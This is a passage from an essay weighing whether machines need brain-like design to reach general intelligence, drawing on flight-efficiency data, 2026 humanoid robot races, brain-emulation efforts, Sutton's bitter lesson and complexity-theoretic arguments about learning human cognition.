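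The figure for the wandering albatross comes from *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (Fernandez, 2020). The bird averages 12 metres a second over the ground and uses about 0.05 kilojoules a second in flight, so it covers 240 metres per kilojoule. Multiplying by its weight, which ranges from 5.9 to 12.7 kilograms, gives 1.4 to 3.0 kilogram-metres per joule (kg·m/J), meaning that one joule moves 1.4 to 3.0 kilograms of bird one metre.

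| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4 to 3.0 | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065 to 0.36 | 100,000 to 600,000 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39 to 0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model aeroplane) | 0.086 to 0.16 | 32 |
| Wright Flyer (1903) | 0.022 to 0.061 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (added in 2022) | 111.7 | 1,490 |

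In 2020 AI Impacts concluded that animals outperformed machines on both measures. On the first, the albatross was two to eight times better than the 747, the best machine. On the second, distance alone, the butterfly was 3,000 to 20,000 times better than the model aeroplane that had crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel.

The ranking depends on the measure. A butterfly goes much further than a 747 on a kilojoule because it weighs about half a gram. When the measure also accounts for mass, the 747 scores higher than even the most generous estimate for the butterfly. Neither measure includes speed, and a 747 cruises at about 900 kilometres an hour, roughly 20 times the albatross's average. Airlines pay for the extra fuel to get several hundred people across an ocean overnight.

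Being free to choose the measure could let anyone make either side win, so it is sensible to decide what the work is for and pick the measure before looking at the scores. For the argument about minds, the relevant measure is usually how well a system does a task, with energy counting only as part of the cost. By that measure, the flight data don't strongly support either side. They show that a machine can be much less efficient than an animal and still be the one people use.

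### One battery charge

The October 2022 update to AI Impacts (2020) adds the Airbus Zephyr S, a 75-kilogram uncrewed solar aircraft, and reverses one of the two original results. Measured by mass times distance per unit of energy, the Zephyr scores 111.7 kg·m/J, which makes it about 50 times as efficient as the albatross. Measured by distance per unit of energy alone, the butterfly still leads by a factor of roughly 200.

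The new score is wrong because of how AI Impacts calculated it. According to AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022), the aircraft carries 24 kilograms of batteries that hold 435 watt-hours per kilogram, for a total of 10,440 watt-hours, or about 37,600 kilojoules. AI Impacts divides the 56,000 kilometres of a single flight by this amount, as if the aircraft had flown the whole way on one charge, but the sun recharged the batteries every day. By this method, the same aircraft would be twice as efficient if it stayed up twice as long.

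The page also gives the wrong length for the 2022 flight. It lists 26 days, the length of a flight reported by Airbus (2018), but the US Army statement quoted on the page gives 1,500 hours, or about 62 days. The error doesn't affect the score, because the calculation doesn't use the flight's length, but it does affect any attempt to correct the calculation.

If the Zephyr drained its batteries completely on each of 62 nights, its score would fall from 111.7 to about 1.8 kg·m/J, inside the range for the albatross. That score still leaves out the energy it used by day, when such an aircraft's solar cells power its motors directly, according to *General Design Considerations for Solar-Electric High-Altitude Long-Endurance Aircraft* (2024). If days took as much energy as nights, the score would be about 0.9, a little above the best estimate for the 747. If the aircraft used only half of its battery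 each night, the scores of 1.8 and 0.9 would both double.

The albatross gets free energy too. It gains speed by climbing and diving between slow air near the waves and faster air above. National Geographic puts the resulting force at about ten times what the bird could produce by flapping. AI Impacts left wind energy out of every score, and one could argue that it should leave out sunlight as well. But the Zephyr would then use almost no energy that counts, and its efficiency would have no meaningful value, so it is a poor aircraft to use in this comparison.

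Without it, the 2020 conclusion stands, and evolution is still slightly ahead on efficiency. Either way, AI Impacts calls its whole comparison weak evidence, because it chose the cases informally and none of the animals or machines had evolved or been designed purely to score well on either measure.

### Engines and bird muscle

Even if birds use energy better than aeroplanes do, people still learned to fly, and Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that the engine was the main reason. His graph plots engines' power per unit of weight against the year and marks the level for bird muscle. Engines improved steadily through the nineteenth century and reached that level at about the time the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

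Basic mechanics explains why power for weight matters so much. To hold its height, an aeroplane needs

power per kilogram = g × speed / (lift ÷ drag)

where g is the strength of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At 13 metres a second, with eight times as much lift as drag, this comes to about 16 watts for every kilogram of aeroplane, fuel and pilot, before any losses in the propeller. A steam engine heavy enough to need most of its power just to lift itself can't manage that. A lighter engine can, even on a poor wing. By AI Impacts' figures, the Wright Flyer was about 50 times less efficient than an albatross, and it flew anyway.

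Kokotajlo concludes that the Wrights' insight and experiments determined who invented the aeroplane but not the decade in which it was invented. He argues that more engine power makes it easier to find a design that works, because more designs do. Some designs would still fail, as Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have even with an engine 100 times as powerful. He expects greater size and more training to make working neural networks easier to find in the same way, and he uses the aeroplane case mainly to counter arguments from the brain's complexity.

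The formula also shows that a better wing reduces the power needed for flight. In 1979 a cyclist pedalled the Gossamer Albatross, one of the machines in AI Impacts' table, across the English Channel. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle at its best produces about a tenth as much power for its weight as bird muscle. So people could fly with an engine well below the bar on his graph once designers had very light materials and 76 more years of knowledge about wings. The power for weight of bird muscle is therefore roughly the level at which flight became feasible for the engineers of 1903, rather than a physical threshold.

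Kokotajlo himself calls the case weak evidence about AI because it is only one example. He would like to see a thorough study of other attempts to build something with an obvious counterpart in nature, and would consider it strong evidence if flight turned out to be typical. The data are also limited. He and his assistant couldn't find figures for many engines, many of the steam engine figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, and the bird figure used for comparison comes from a single species. These problems probably don't change the result much. Hindsight is a larger worry. Kokotajlo deserves credit for choosing power for weight before he collected the data, but he chose it more than a century after powered flight had succeeded, when the right measure was much more obvious than in 1880.

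Another objection is that the Wrights studied birds closely. They watched buzzards twist the tips of their wings to keep their balance, and they built a glider whose wings twisted in a similar way. They borrowed this principle but left out the feathers and the flapping. The case supports "a different design" if that means one that borrows selectively, but it gives little support to the idea that builders can succeed without studying the original.

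### Wheels, then legs

Running is a clearer case of a machine outdoing the body by different means. Stephenson's Rocket, a steam locomotive, reached about 48 kilometres an hour in 1829, while the fastest half-marathon runner in history averages 22. The locomotive used wheels instead of legs, but it needed rails, and most of its successors need roads. A machine that outdoes the body through a different design often needs people to rebuild its surroundings first.

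Machines with legs took almost two centuries longer. On 19 April 2026 a humanoid robot called Lightning, made by the Chinese phone company Honor, won a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds. That was faster than the human record, which Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) gives as 57 minutes 20 seconds, set a month earlier by the Ugandan runner Jacob Kiplimo. ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026) gives the record as 56 minutes 42 seconds. The previous year's winning robot took 2 hours 40 minutes.

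Most of the field did much worse. 聯合新聞網's *北京機器人半馬賽 百餘隊競速* (2026), a report from a Taiwanese news site, says that 47 of 102 teams (46 percent) finished. In 2025, six of 21 (29 percent) did. Nearly everyone who starts an ordinary road race finishes it. The finishing rate is better evidence of how reliable the robots are than the winning time, which shows what the best one can do on a good day.

The robots also ran under easier rules than people do. Teams could change batteries at set points, according to The Straits Times' *Droids ran a half-marathon this weekend in record time* (2026), and some had to rescue robots that tripped on kerbs or began to smoke. About 40 percent of the entrants steered themselves, and even they could get human help in four specified situations, as 李 (2026) reports. Organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. One remote-controlled robot, also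 from Honor, finished in 48 minutes 19 seconds, for an adjusted time of about 58 minutes.

Shortly before the finish, one of the Lightning robots hit a barricade and fell, and people helped it up. ECNS and Smithsonian magazine identify it as the winner, while The Straits Times says it was the remote-controlled one, so the winning run may not have been unaided. Tiangong Ultra, the 2025 champion, is a safer example of an unaided run. 任 (2026), in *影／北京觀眾驚呼「今年機器人跑真快！」 去年冠軍進化神速*, reports that it finished in about 1 hour 15 minutes with no human intervention. That would have put it ahead of the fastest woman in the human race that day but behind the fastest man.

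By August the doubts about outside help mattered less. Yicai Global's *Androids Shatter Human Records at Second Humanoid Robots Olympics in Beijing* (2026) reports times for Tiangong Ultra in track races where operators gave only the command to start:

| Distance | Robot | Human record | Robot's average speed | Human's average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 9.39 s | 9.58 s | 10.6 m/s | 10.4 m/s |
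| 400 m | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 10.5 m/s | 9.3 m/s |
| 1,500 m | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26 s | 10.6 m/s | 7.3 m/s |
| Half-marathon (Lightning, April) | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s | 7.0 m/s | 6.1 m/s |

The robot barely beats the best sprinter over 100 metres, but it holds the same speed for 1,500 metres, where the best human runner has slowed by 30 percent. It doesn't tire as muscle does, but heat and battery charge limit it, and engineers can work on both. Lightning has a liquid-cooling system that draws on Honor's experience with phones.

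These robots show that machines can also win by imitating nature's design, though in running, imitation took much longer to succeed than wheels did. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) quotes an Honor engineer who says the team modelled the robot on outstanding human athletes and gave it legs about 95 centimetres long.

The roboticist Alan Fern, cited in Smithsonian magazine, thinks the race reflects the quality of Chinese hardware manufacturing more than any scientific advance. He may well be right, but that matters less here because the analogy is about what engineers can build and doesn't require new science. He also questions whether fast running leads to useful work, and that objection is harder to answer.

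### One job at a time

Zhao Mingguo, a robotics researcher at Tsinghua University, told reporters at the race that robots can certainly surpass people in any one respect, just as cars are faster and planes fly higher. He meant it as reassurance, but it is also a serious objection to the analogy, because every machine so far in this section outperforms bodies at only one job. An albatross can land on a rough sea, catch a squid and raise a chick with the same body it uses to fly, and a 747 can't do any of these. A human runner can stop halfway, tie a shoelace and climb a fence.

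General intelligence is this kind of range. A record of machines outdoing bodies at narrow tasks is good evidence that machines can become superhuman at particular mental tasks, as calculators and chess programs had already shown, but poor evidence that one machine will become superhuman at nearly all of them.

One answer is that a collection of machines can cover the range together. AI Impacts defines superhuman AI as such a set of systems, and transport already works this way, with ships, lorries and aircraft each doing a part. But people still have to choose among the vehicles and move the cargo between them.

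A better answer is that computers differ from other machines in this respect. A wing's shape determines what it can do, and a lorry can't become a helicopter, but a computer can change jobs by loading another program, as Turing pointed out. A wide range of abilities should therefore be much easier to achieve in a computer than in other machines. This seems right, but it relies on the universality of computers. The record of machines outdoing bodies adds nothing to it, so that record offers little support where the argument about minds needs it most.

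Flight is also easier to define than intelligence. The Wrights knew within seconds whether a machine had flown, and a wind tunnel let them measure the lift of a small wing in an afternoon. Nobody has a similar way to measure good judgement. Testing one mental task at a time helps when the task has a clear result, but when people can't agree on what counts as doing a task well, there may be no clear sign that a machine has succeeded.

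### Choosing the cases

Anyone who lists machines that beat bodies will think of cars before artificial kidneys. Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the chance that a run of results will continue, gives a sense of how much this could matter:

chance of success next time = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

Five successes in five cases give 6/7, or about 86 percent. If the person who made the list forgot five failures, the true record is five in ten, and the estimate falls to 50 percent. The drop shows that a list of successes is much weaker evidence when nobody has counted the failures. Neither number is a real forecast about brains, because the rule assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, which is the point in dispute.

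The Zephyr is a small example of the problem. AI Impacts added it because it stood out as very efficient, so its inclusion depended partly on the result. The group disclosed this and said it had chosen the other cases informally. A fairer test would first list the body's functions, from pumping blood to healing a cut, and then record whether a machine does each one better and by what measure.

Such a list would have its own problem, because machines may later succeed where they have failed so far. Legged robots would have counted against the analogy in 2025 and for it a year later. If someone counts every success and answers every failure with "not yet", no result can prove them wrong. This is a reason to attach dates to the claim when using it to make predictions. Without dates, it supports only the view that machines can exceed people eventually.

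### Hands and repairs

Machines probably haven't outdone the human hand yet, at least as a whole organ. It has more than 20 movable joints and about 17,000 touch receptors on the palm side, and a person can use it to thread a needle, knead dough or find a key at the bottom of a bag.

Machines have solved the Rubik's Cube better without hands than with them. In 2025 students at Purdue University built a machine that solved one in 0.103 seconds, about 30 times faster than the best people. It has no hand, only motors that grip the six faces and turn them directly. In 2019 OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn the cube, with a separate program choosing the moves. The hand succeeded in 60 percent of attempts on scrambles of average difficulty and 20 percent on the hardest. Robot hands have improved since then, but in factories, machines without fingers place tens of thousands of components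 an hour on circuit boards, while people still do much of the work with cables and soft materials.

Part of the difficulty is touch. A hand constantly adjusts its grip to small slips that a camera can't see, and soft objects are hard to simulate because they change shape when held. Training data is also scarce. Developers of language models started with a vast supply of existing text, but nobody had been recording the forces in people's fingertips. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is easier to make computers do well on adult tests of reasoning than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. If that is still roughly true, the lag in robot hands is no evidence that machines will lag in thinking. It also suggests that bodies and minds differ enough that evidence from one is an unreliable guide to the other.

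Lightning's speed has not yet led to much practical use. The Nation Thailand's *China's humanoid robots storm past runners in the Beijing race* (2026) reports that commercial uses for humanoid robots remain largely at the trial stage. When a reporter asked what Lightning might be used for, the Honor engineer mentioned selling the company's products in its shops.

Machines are further behind at repairing themselves. A broken bone heals in a couple of months. Kokotajlo lists regrowth, long-distance soaring and taking off from rough ground among the abilities of birds that aircraft never acquired. He argues that aircraft turned out not to need them because they have mechanics, fuel and runways instead. That is true, but it means that the record was achieved by the machines and the people who look after them together. The same is true of the robots in Beijing, whose engineers followed them in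 electric carts.

Repair is a much smaller problem for a program than for a robot. Somebody still has to replace a broken chip, but engineers can then restart the program from a saved copy.

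## Must a machine be built like a brain to be generally intelligent?

Most of the machines that outdid bodies were designed differently from them, although the robots that ran in Beijing copied human legs and also won. Premise 4 similarly claims that thinking requires no feature found only in brains. How plausible this is depends on what "like a brain" means. In *It works like the brain. So?*, Cronin (2014) complained that journalists used the phrase for nearly every new AI system. He pointed out that a system can resemble a brain in many ways, and only a fraction of them will prove important.

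The most brain-like machine would be an emulation, which reproduces a whole brain neuron by neuron or in even finer detail. Builders could instead copy only the brain's learning rules, the way experience changes the connections between neurons, and let the machine learn everything for itself. They could also copy just the broad architecture. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small set of weights to every patch of an image, an idea inspired by the visual cortex. Or they could build a machine that does the same task without copying how the brain does it, as the programmers of early chess computers did.

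Anyone who denies premise 4 has to say which of these a machine needs. For example, they could think it needs the brain's learning rules but not its cells.

Today's AI systems already resemble brains in some ways. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) traces them to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. The idea of storing knowledge in the strengths of connections also came from neuroscience. About a decade ago, the leading language programs were recurrent networks, in which signals loop back as they do in the brain. But the transformer, introduced in 2017, dropped those loops and soon replaced recurrent networks. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* takes this as a sign that AI will keep diverging from neuroscience, though it notes that the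 transformer's high energy use has revived interest in recurrent designs.

Hurt's *AI and the Human Brain* quotes the opposite view, that the most biologically inspired models perform best and that this is no accident. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because neural networks have beaten programs without them, but the most brain-like networks have not been the most successful.

### Copying a whole brain

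In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces the original's outputs by any method, while an emulation does so by running the same internal processes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style well, but if asked about a childhood holiday the diary never mentions, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation of her brain would find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

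Building an emulation takes a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its neurons at work, and a computer model fitted to both. Researchers have completed wiring maps of the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly, and the cost of tracing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, thinks new methods could map a mouse's 70 million neurons for $100 million, or about $1.40 each. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion. So far, researchers have imaged one cubic millimetre of human cortex in the detail needed for such a map. That sample is less than a millionth of the brain, and they have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in it.

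Recording brain activity is further behind, because it has to be done in a living brain, whereas researchers can spend years slicing and photographing a dead one. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. Even for *C. elegans*, which has only 302, the best recordings cover about half.

Computing power is less of an obstacle. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of natural speed. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron an average of 600 connections, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a smaller but more detailed model of the mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing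 to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, reports that German researchers have run a network with as many neurons as the human cortex. He also quotes Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, who says that simulating something the size of a brain isn't the same as simulating the brain. A review described in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* argues that measurement limits how good a copy can be.

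It can be hard to tell whether a claimed brain emulation is real. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked, groomed itself and fed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* puts the brain model at more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Two weeks later, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington posted a paper on an experiment it had begun in December. The team had connected a roundworm's neural wiring to a virtual fly's body and trained it to walk by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for successful attempts. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, this fly walked too. Worms have no legs, so the skill must have come from the training.

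Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that Eon's brain model merely switched on routines already programmed into the body. According to The Transmitter, Eon used reinforcement learning to join the parts but had not published enough detail to settle how the virtual fly walked. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, agreed that it was not a full copy of a real fly. Carboncopies wants researchers to judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire as they do in a living fly, regardless of how well the virtual fly finds food.

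Brunton's experiment counts against Eon but slightly supports premise 4, because it shows that a controller quite unlike a fly's brain can move a fly's body. However, walking across a simulated floor is an easy test.

On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced a plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain (The Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026). The team hopes to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people. The scans measure blood flow and magnetic fields but can't pick out single neurons, so the result would be what Zanichelli and colleagues call a simulation.

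Schons finds it plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades, and Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. If general intelligence required copying a brain this closely, we would not have generally intelligent machines before then. But few people who doubt premise 4 think such a close copy is necessary.

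### Possible is not the same as affordable

Turing's argument from universality is the most general reason to think that a machine need not be built like a brain to be generally intelligent. But it assumes that the machine has enough time and storage, and doesn't establish how much it would need.

Some problems are computable in principle but would take too long to solve in practice. A computer could play perfect chess by working out the value of every legal position, but there are roughly 5 × 10^44 of them. At a billion billion positions a second, this would take about a billion times the age of the universe. *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity* (van Rooij, 2018) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argues that the resources a computation needs matter to philosophers as well as engineers. Kevin Kelly made the same point against superhuman AI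 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He wrote that all computers are equivalent if we ignore time, but that in the real world time can be a matter of life or death. He concluded that the only practical way to get very human-like thought may be to run it on something very like human tissue.

There are two reasons to doubt that simulating a human brain would take an impractical amount of hardware or energy. First, the brain does its work with a finite number of parts and about 20 watts, so at least one physical system can do it without vast resources. Second, although chips might be a bad match for the work, Schons estimates that about 20,000 graphics chips could run a human-sized model with very simple neurons, and several companies already own that many. A faithful model could need far more chips if it had to follow individual molecules, and nobody knows how much of that detail matters.

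The other reason is that a machine rarely needs the exact answer. Chess programs beat every human player without solving chess, by finding good enough moves. Whether a machine unlike a brain can achieve general intelligence with a practical amount of computing therefore depends on whether people can find good enough shortcuts. The history of AI provides some evidence about where such shortcuts come from.

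### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more and more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, and by a large margin. He argues that researchers plan as if they will always have today's computers. If that were so, adding their own knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and within slightly more time than a typical project lasts, a method that can use the extra computation overtakes one that can't.

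In chess, most researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game into computers. The computer that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search instead. Sutton recalls that those researchers were not good losers, and objected that brute force wasn't how people played. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. Researchers first tried to avoid search by using human knowledge, and succeeded when they combined search with programs that learned by playing against themselves.

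Speech recognition followed the same pattern. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American military research agency, some entrants built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their systems. Others used hidden Markov models, which infer the most likely words from statistics and need much more computation. The statistical methods won, and neural networks, which use even less built-in knowledge, later improved on them. In computer vision, early researchers programmed their systems to detect edges or cylinders, while modern networks learn which features to detect.

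Sutton expects search and learning to keep improving with more computation. He thinks the contents of minds, such as our ideas of space and objects, are too complicated to write down, so builders should supply only methods for discovering them.

Sutton argues against programming in how people *think* they think, though his essay is often taken as an argument against copying brains. A chess master's account of his reasoning is very different from the rule by which his neurons learn. If someone discovered that rule and it improved with scale, it would be the kind of general method Sutton recommends. Even the convolutions he mentions in his vision example were inspired by the visual cortex.

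His cases also have a selection problem, like the examples of machines that outperform bodies. Games, speech and image recognition all have clear scores and plenty of practice material. They are good evidence that brain-like design is unnecessary for tasks of that kind, but weaker evidence that it is unnecessary for running a company, where a learner gets few attempts and waits years for the result. The lesson also depends on computation continuing to get cheaper.

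### What a complicated brain tells us

An objector might reply that the brain is far more complicated than any program Sutton admires, and that nobody understands how it works. Kokotajlo, whose comparison of engines with bird muscle appeared earlier, thinks this is almost no evidence that building an intelligent machine will be hard. His argument has four steps:

1. Evolution tends to produce designs that are complex, efficient and puzzling, even where a simple and wasteful one would be good enough for human purposes.
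2. The brain would therefore look the way it does whether or not a large, simple network could match it.
3. So the brain's complexity tells us very little about whether such a network could.
4. An objector has to name a particular feature of the brain, then show both that a machine needs it and that engineers won't obtain it fairly soon after they can build and train large enough networks.

The first step rests on how evolution works. Even if a simple brain ten times the size would be as clever as ours, it would use ten times the energy and be hard to carry around, so natural selection would favour modules that achieve the same thing in less space. A childhood ten times as long would supply more experience but also more chances to be eaten, so selection would favour instincts. Some of the brain's complexity may have nothing to do with ability. A very capable animal with no instincts might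 not try to reproduce, and Kokotajlo suggests that much of the brain's built-in machinery is there to make sure the animal does.

The third step applies Bayes' rule, which determines how much an observation should change a belief. Suppose we start 50 percent confident that a large, simple network would be enough. Suppose also that the brain had a 99 percent chance of looking complicated if this is true, and a 100 percent chance if it is false. Then learning that the brain looks complicated should lower our confidence only to 49.7 percent.

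This seems right, but the brain's complexity is equally poor evidence that a simple network *would* be enough, so the argument removes an objection without giving premise 4 much direct support. It also doesn't apply to someone who has studied a particular feature and found that ability collapses without it.

Step 4 is harder to satisfy if the objector wants to show that machines can never exceed people, because that requires a feature engineers can never reproduce. An objector who only wants to show that present methods will fail needs a feature that bigger networks and more training won't supply. Kokotajlo works through one candidate, the ability to learn from little data. He sketches a respectable argument for it but doesn't accept it, partly because he hasn't checked its claims.

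### Can computation or learning get there at all?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system. Such a system keeps changing, has no fixed boundaries, and behaves differently in each new context. They say no mathematics can model it well enough to predict what it will do. They conclude that computers can't have human intelligence, since computers can only run mathematical models. In their view, learning from data doesn't help, because the past of a complex system isn't a representative sample of its future, as in a conversation, where each remark changes what the next one can mean.

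Nobody will probably ever write equations that predict what a particular person says next, but a machine can be intelligent without predicting anybody. Engineers can't calculate the exact path of turbulent air over a wing, yet they build aircraft that fly through it. Turing made a similar reply about the nervous system, saying that a digital machine could give the right sort of answer without giving the exact one.

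Landgrebe and Smith's view of language has also held up poorly. One chapter of their book argues that machines will not master language, but a few months after the book came out, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which converses fluently. They can answer that fluent conversation isn't mastery in their sense, since the program means nothing by its words. That may be so, but then their claim is no longer about what machines can do. Their point about a changing world is a stronger objection to present methods, because a network with fixed weights goes out of date as the world changes.

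van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, published in 2024, offer a mathematical proof. They don't deny that thinking is a form of computation. Their claim is that producing human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow so fast that no realistic amount would be enough. Any systems that companies build in the near future are therefore "decoys" at best.

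Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, restates the proof before disputing it. An imaginary engineer can draw as many examples as she likes from a source D. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. She must find a program A, no longer than some limit, that chooses a suitable behaviour more often than chance:

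probability that A's choice is suitable ≥ (suitable behaviours ÷ all behaviours) + ε

If two of ten possible behaviours suit a situation, guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time. Her program only has to beat that by a margin, ε, that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations get more complex, and she doesn't have to succeed on every attempt. The requirement is deliberately weak, because if meeting it is intractable, building a fully human-like machine must be too.

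The proof then links her task to a problem that computer scientists have shown to be hard. In that problem, someone receives examples and must tell whether some short program gets every one right or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If the engineer had a fast method for finding her program, she could use it on these examples and check whether the program it found beat chance. That would solve the hard problem quickly, so her fast method can't exist.

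Guerzhoy argues that the proof goes wrong by changing the meaning of D. At first, D is the source of human situations and behaviour. In the proof, it becomes any source from which a computer can efficiently draw examples. The hard problem requires this broader meaning because its examples may come from something like a code designed to hide every pattern. Human situations and behaviour do have patterns. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and images of the world have edges and surfaces. A method could learn from examples like these and still fail on examples whose patterns are hidden.

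He also shows that the proof would rule out things programs can already do. The mathematics does not depend on the examples being human behaviour, so someone could replace them with labelled photographs and "prove" that no program can learn to recognise images, which programs have done since 2012. The same reasoning would rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

This objection looks decisive against the proof as it stands, though Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human cognition is tractable. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that human behaviour is hard to learn, and account for inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that suit real learning methods to some problems. It would also cover only learning from examples of human behaviour. Machines can become superhuman at a task in other ways, as Go programs did by playing against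 themselves.

### What engineers might still learn from brains

In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Anthony Zador and 26 colleagues, including the AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, make the more modest claim that AI researchers have concentrated on the most recent human abilities, such as language and games, and neglected those people share with other animals. The abilities to move, perceive and cope with surprises evolved over about 500 million years, and language over only a tiny fraction of that time. Zador and his colleagues think the basic ingredients of intelligence, such as flexibility and generalizing from few observations, are present in the older brain circuits.

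"Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI" proposes an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave like its living counterpart. An artificial beaver would have to build dams, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump between branches. According to the paper, understanding how animals do these things would let us build machines that adapt to new surroundings and use much less energy.

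The evidence on robot hands supports the paper's view of what machines lack. But by Kokotajlo's standard, the paper still has to show that a machine needs these abilities for general intelligence. A program that managed a laboratory well but couldn't climb a tree would be superhuman at a great deal of thinking. Language models also learned to write and program without first learning to walk, which is some evidence against the idea that abstract thought has to rest on an animal's skills. The paper mostly argues that neuroscience would speed up AI, which could be true even if neuroscience isn't necessary.

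Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, takes a stronger position in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), predicting that language models will not match the best people in every field but that AI with a learning method like the brain's eventually will. He thinks most of the human brain, including the cortex, starts with very little built-in knowledge and learns by a fairly simple general method. Older regions, such as the brain stem, supply drives like hunger and curiosity that guide what the rest of the brain learns. His main evidence is that people invented language, farming, mathematics and the modern economy with no teacher to copy. He argues that language models mostly learned from what people had already worked out.

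Byrnes accepts premise 4 for the brain's cells and wiring, since he expects the learning method to run on ordinary chips. He rejects the premise only for the learning method itself, though he thinks engineers could find that method without neuroscientists. Once somebody finds it, he expects machines to exceed people by a large margin, perhaps quite suddenly.

But neuroscientists have studied the cortex for more than a century and nobody has yet written that method down, so it may be less simple than he thinks. Language models may also have some of what he says they lack. They now solve some problems that nobody had solved before, so it is harder than it was in 2025 to argue that they only repeat what people have worked out. He could still be right about longer stretches of original work, such as founding a new science, which no existing test measures.

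### Is there a general intelligence to exceed?

Kelly and François Chollet, both writing in 2017, doubted that a machine could have general intelligence because they doubted that people have it. In the essay discussed earlier, Kelly argues that the human mind is specialised, shaped by what our ancestors needed to survive, and occupies one corner of a large space of possible minds. Engineers who try to improve every kind of thinking at once will run into trade-offs, he says, just as a tool that does everything does most things badly. He expects many kinds of artificial minds, each good at different things.

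Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, makes a similar case in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a program sees two binary digits, 0 and 0, and must guess the third. If every sequence is equally likely, half of them continue with 0 and half with 1, so every rule for guessing is right half the time. A method can do well only on particular problems that it suits, and Chollet thinks the brain is suited to the problem of being human. He suggests that a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long.

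The theorem is true of the average over all possible worlds, but the actual world has regularities, such as objects that stay put and causes that come before effects. A method suited to these can work on an enormous range of problems. In a reply to Chollet that same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that beavers build dams and bees build hives, while people can build both and have also gone to the Moon, which no ancestor needed to do. Human intelligence may not be general in the mathematician's sense, but it is clearly more general than a beaver's. General intelligence as defined at the start covers most cognitive tasks, not all possible problems, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. In 2019 Chollet himself proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which makes generality a matter of degree.

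His other argument, that most human ability lies outside the brain in books, tools and other people, is harder to dismiss. A gifted child who grew up alone in the wild would invent very little, and a machine with a better brain might similarly be held back by the rest of civilisation. This is a good reason to doubt that one very clever machine could quickly outdo everyone. But machines can already read most of those books and use many of those tools, and they don't have to work alone.

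Kelly's trade-offs also constrain a brain more than a computer. A skull holds a limited amount of tissue, so improving one ability may take space from another. A company can train a separate program for each kind of work and store them all, so the collection could be superhuman in AI Impacts' sense even if no single program were generally intelligent.

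## How unlike brains are today's AI systems, and what can they do?

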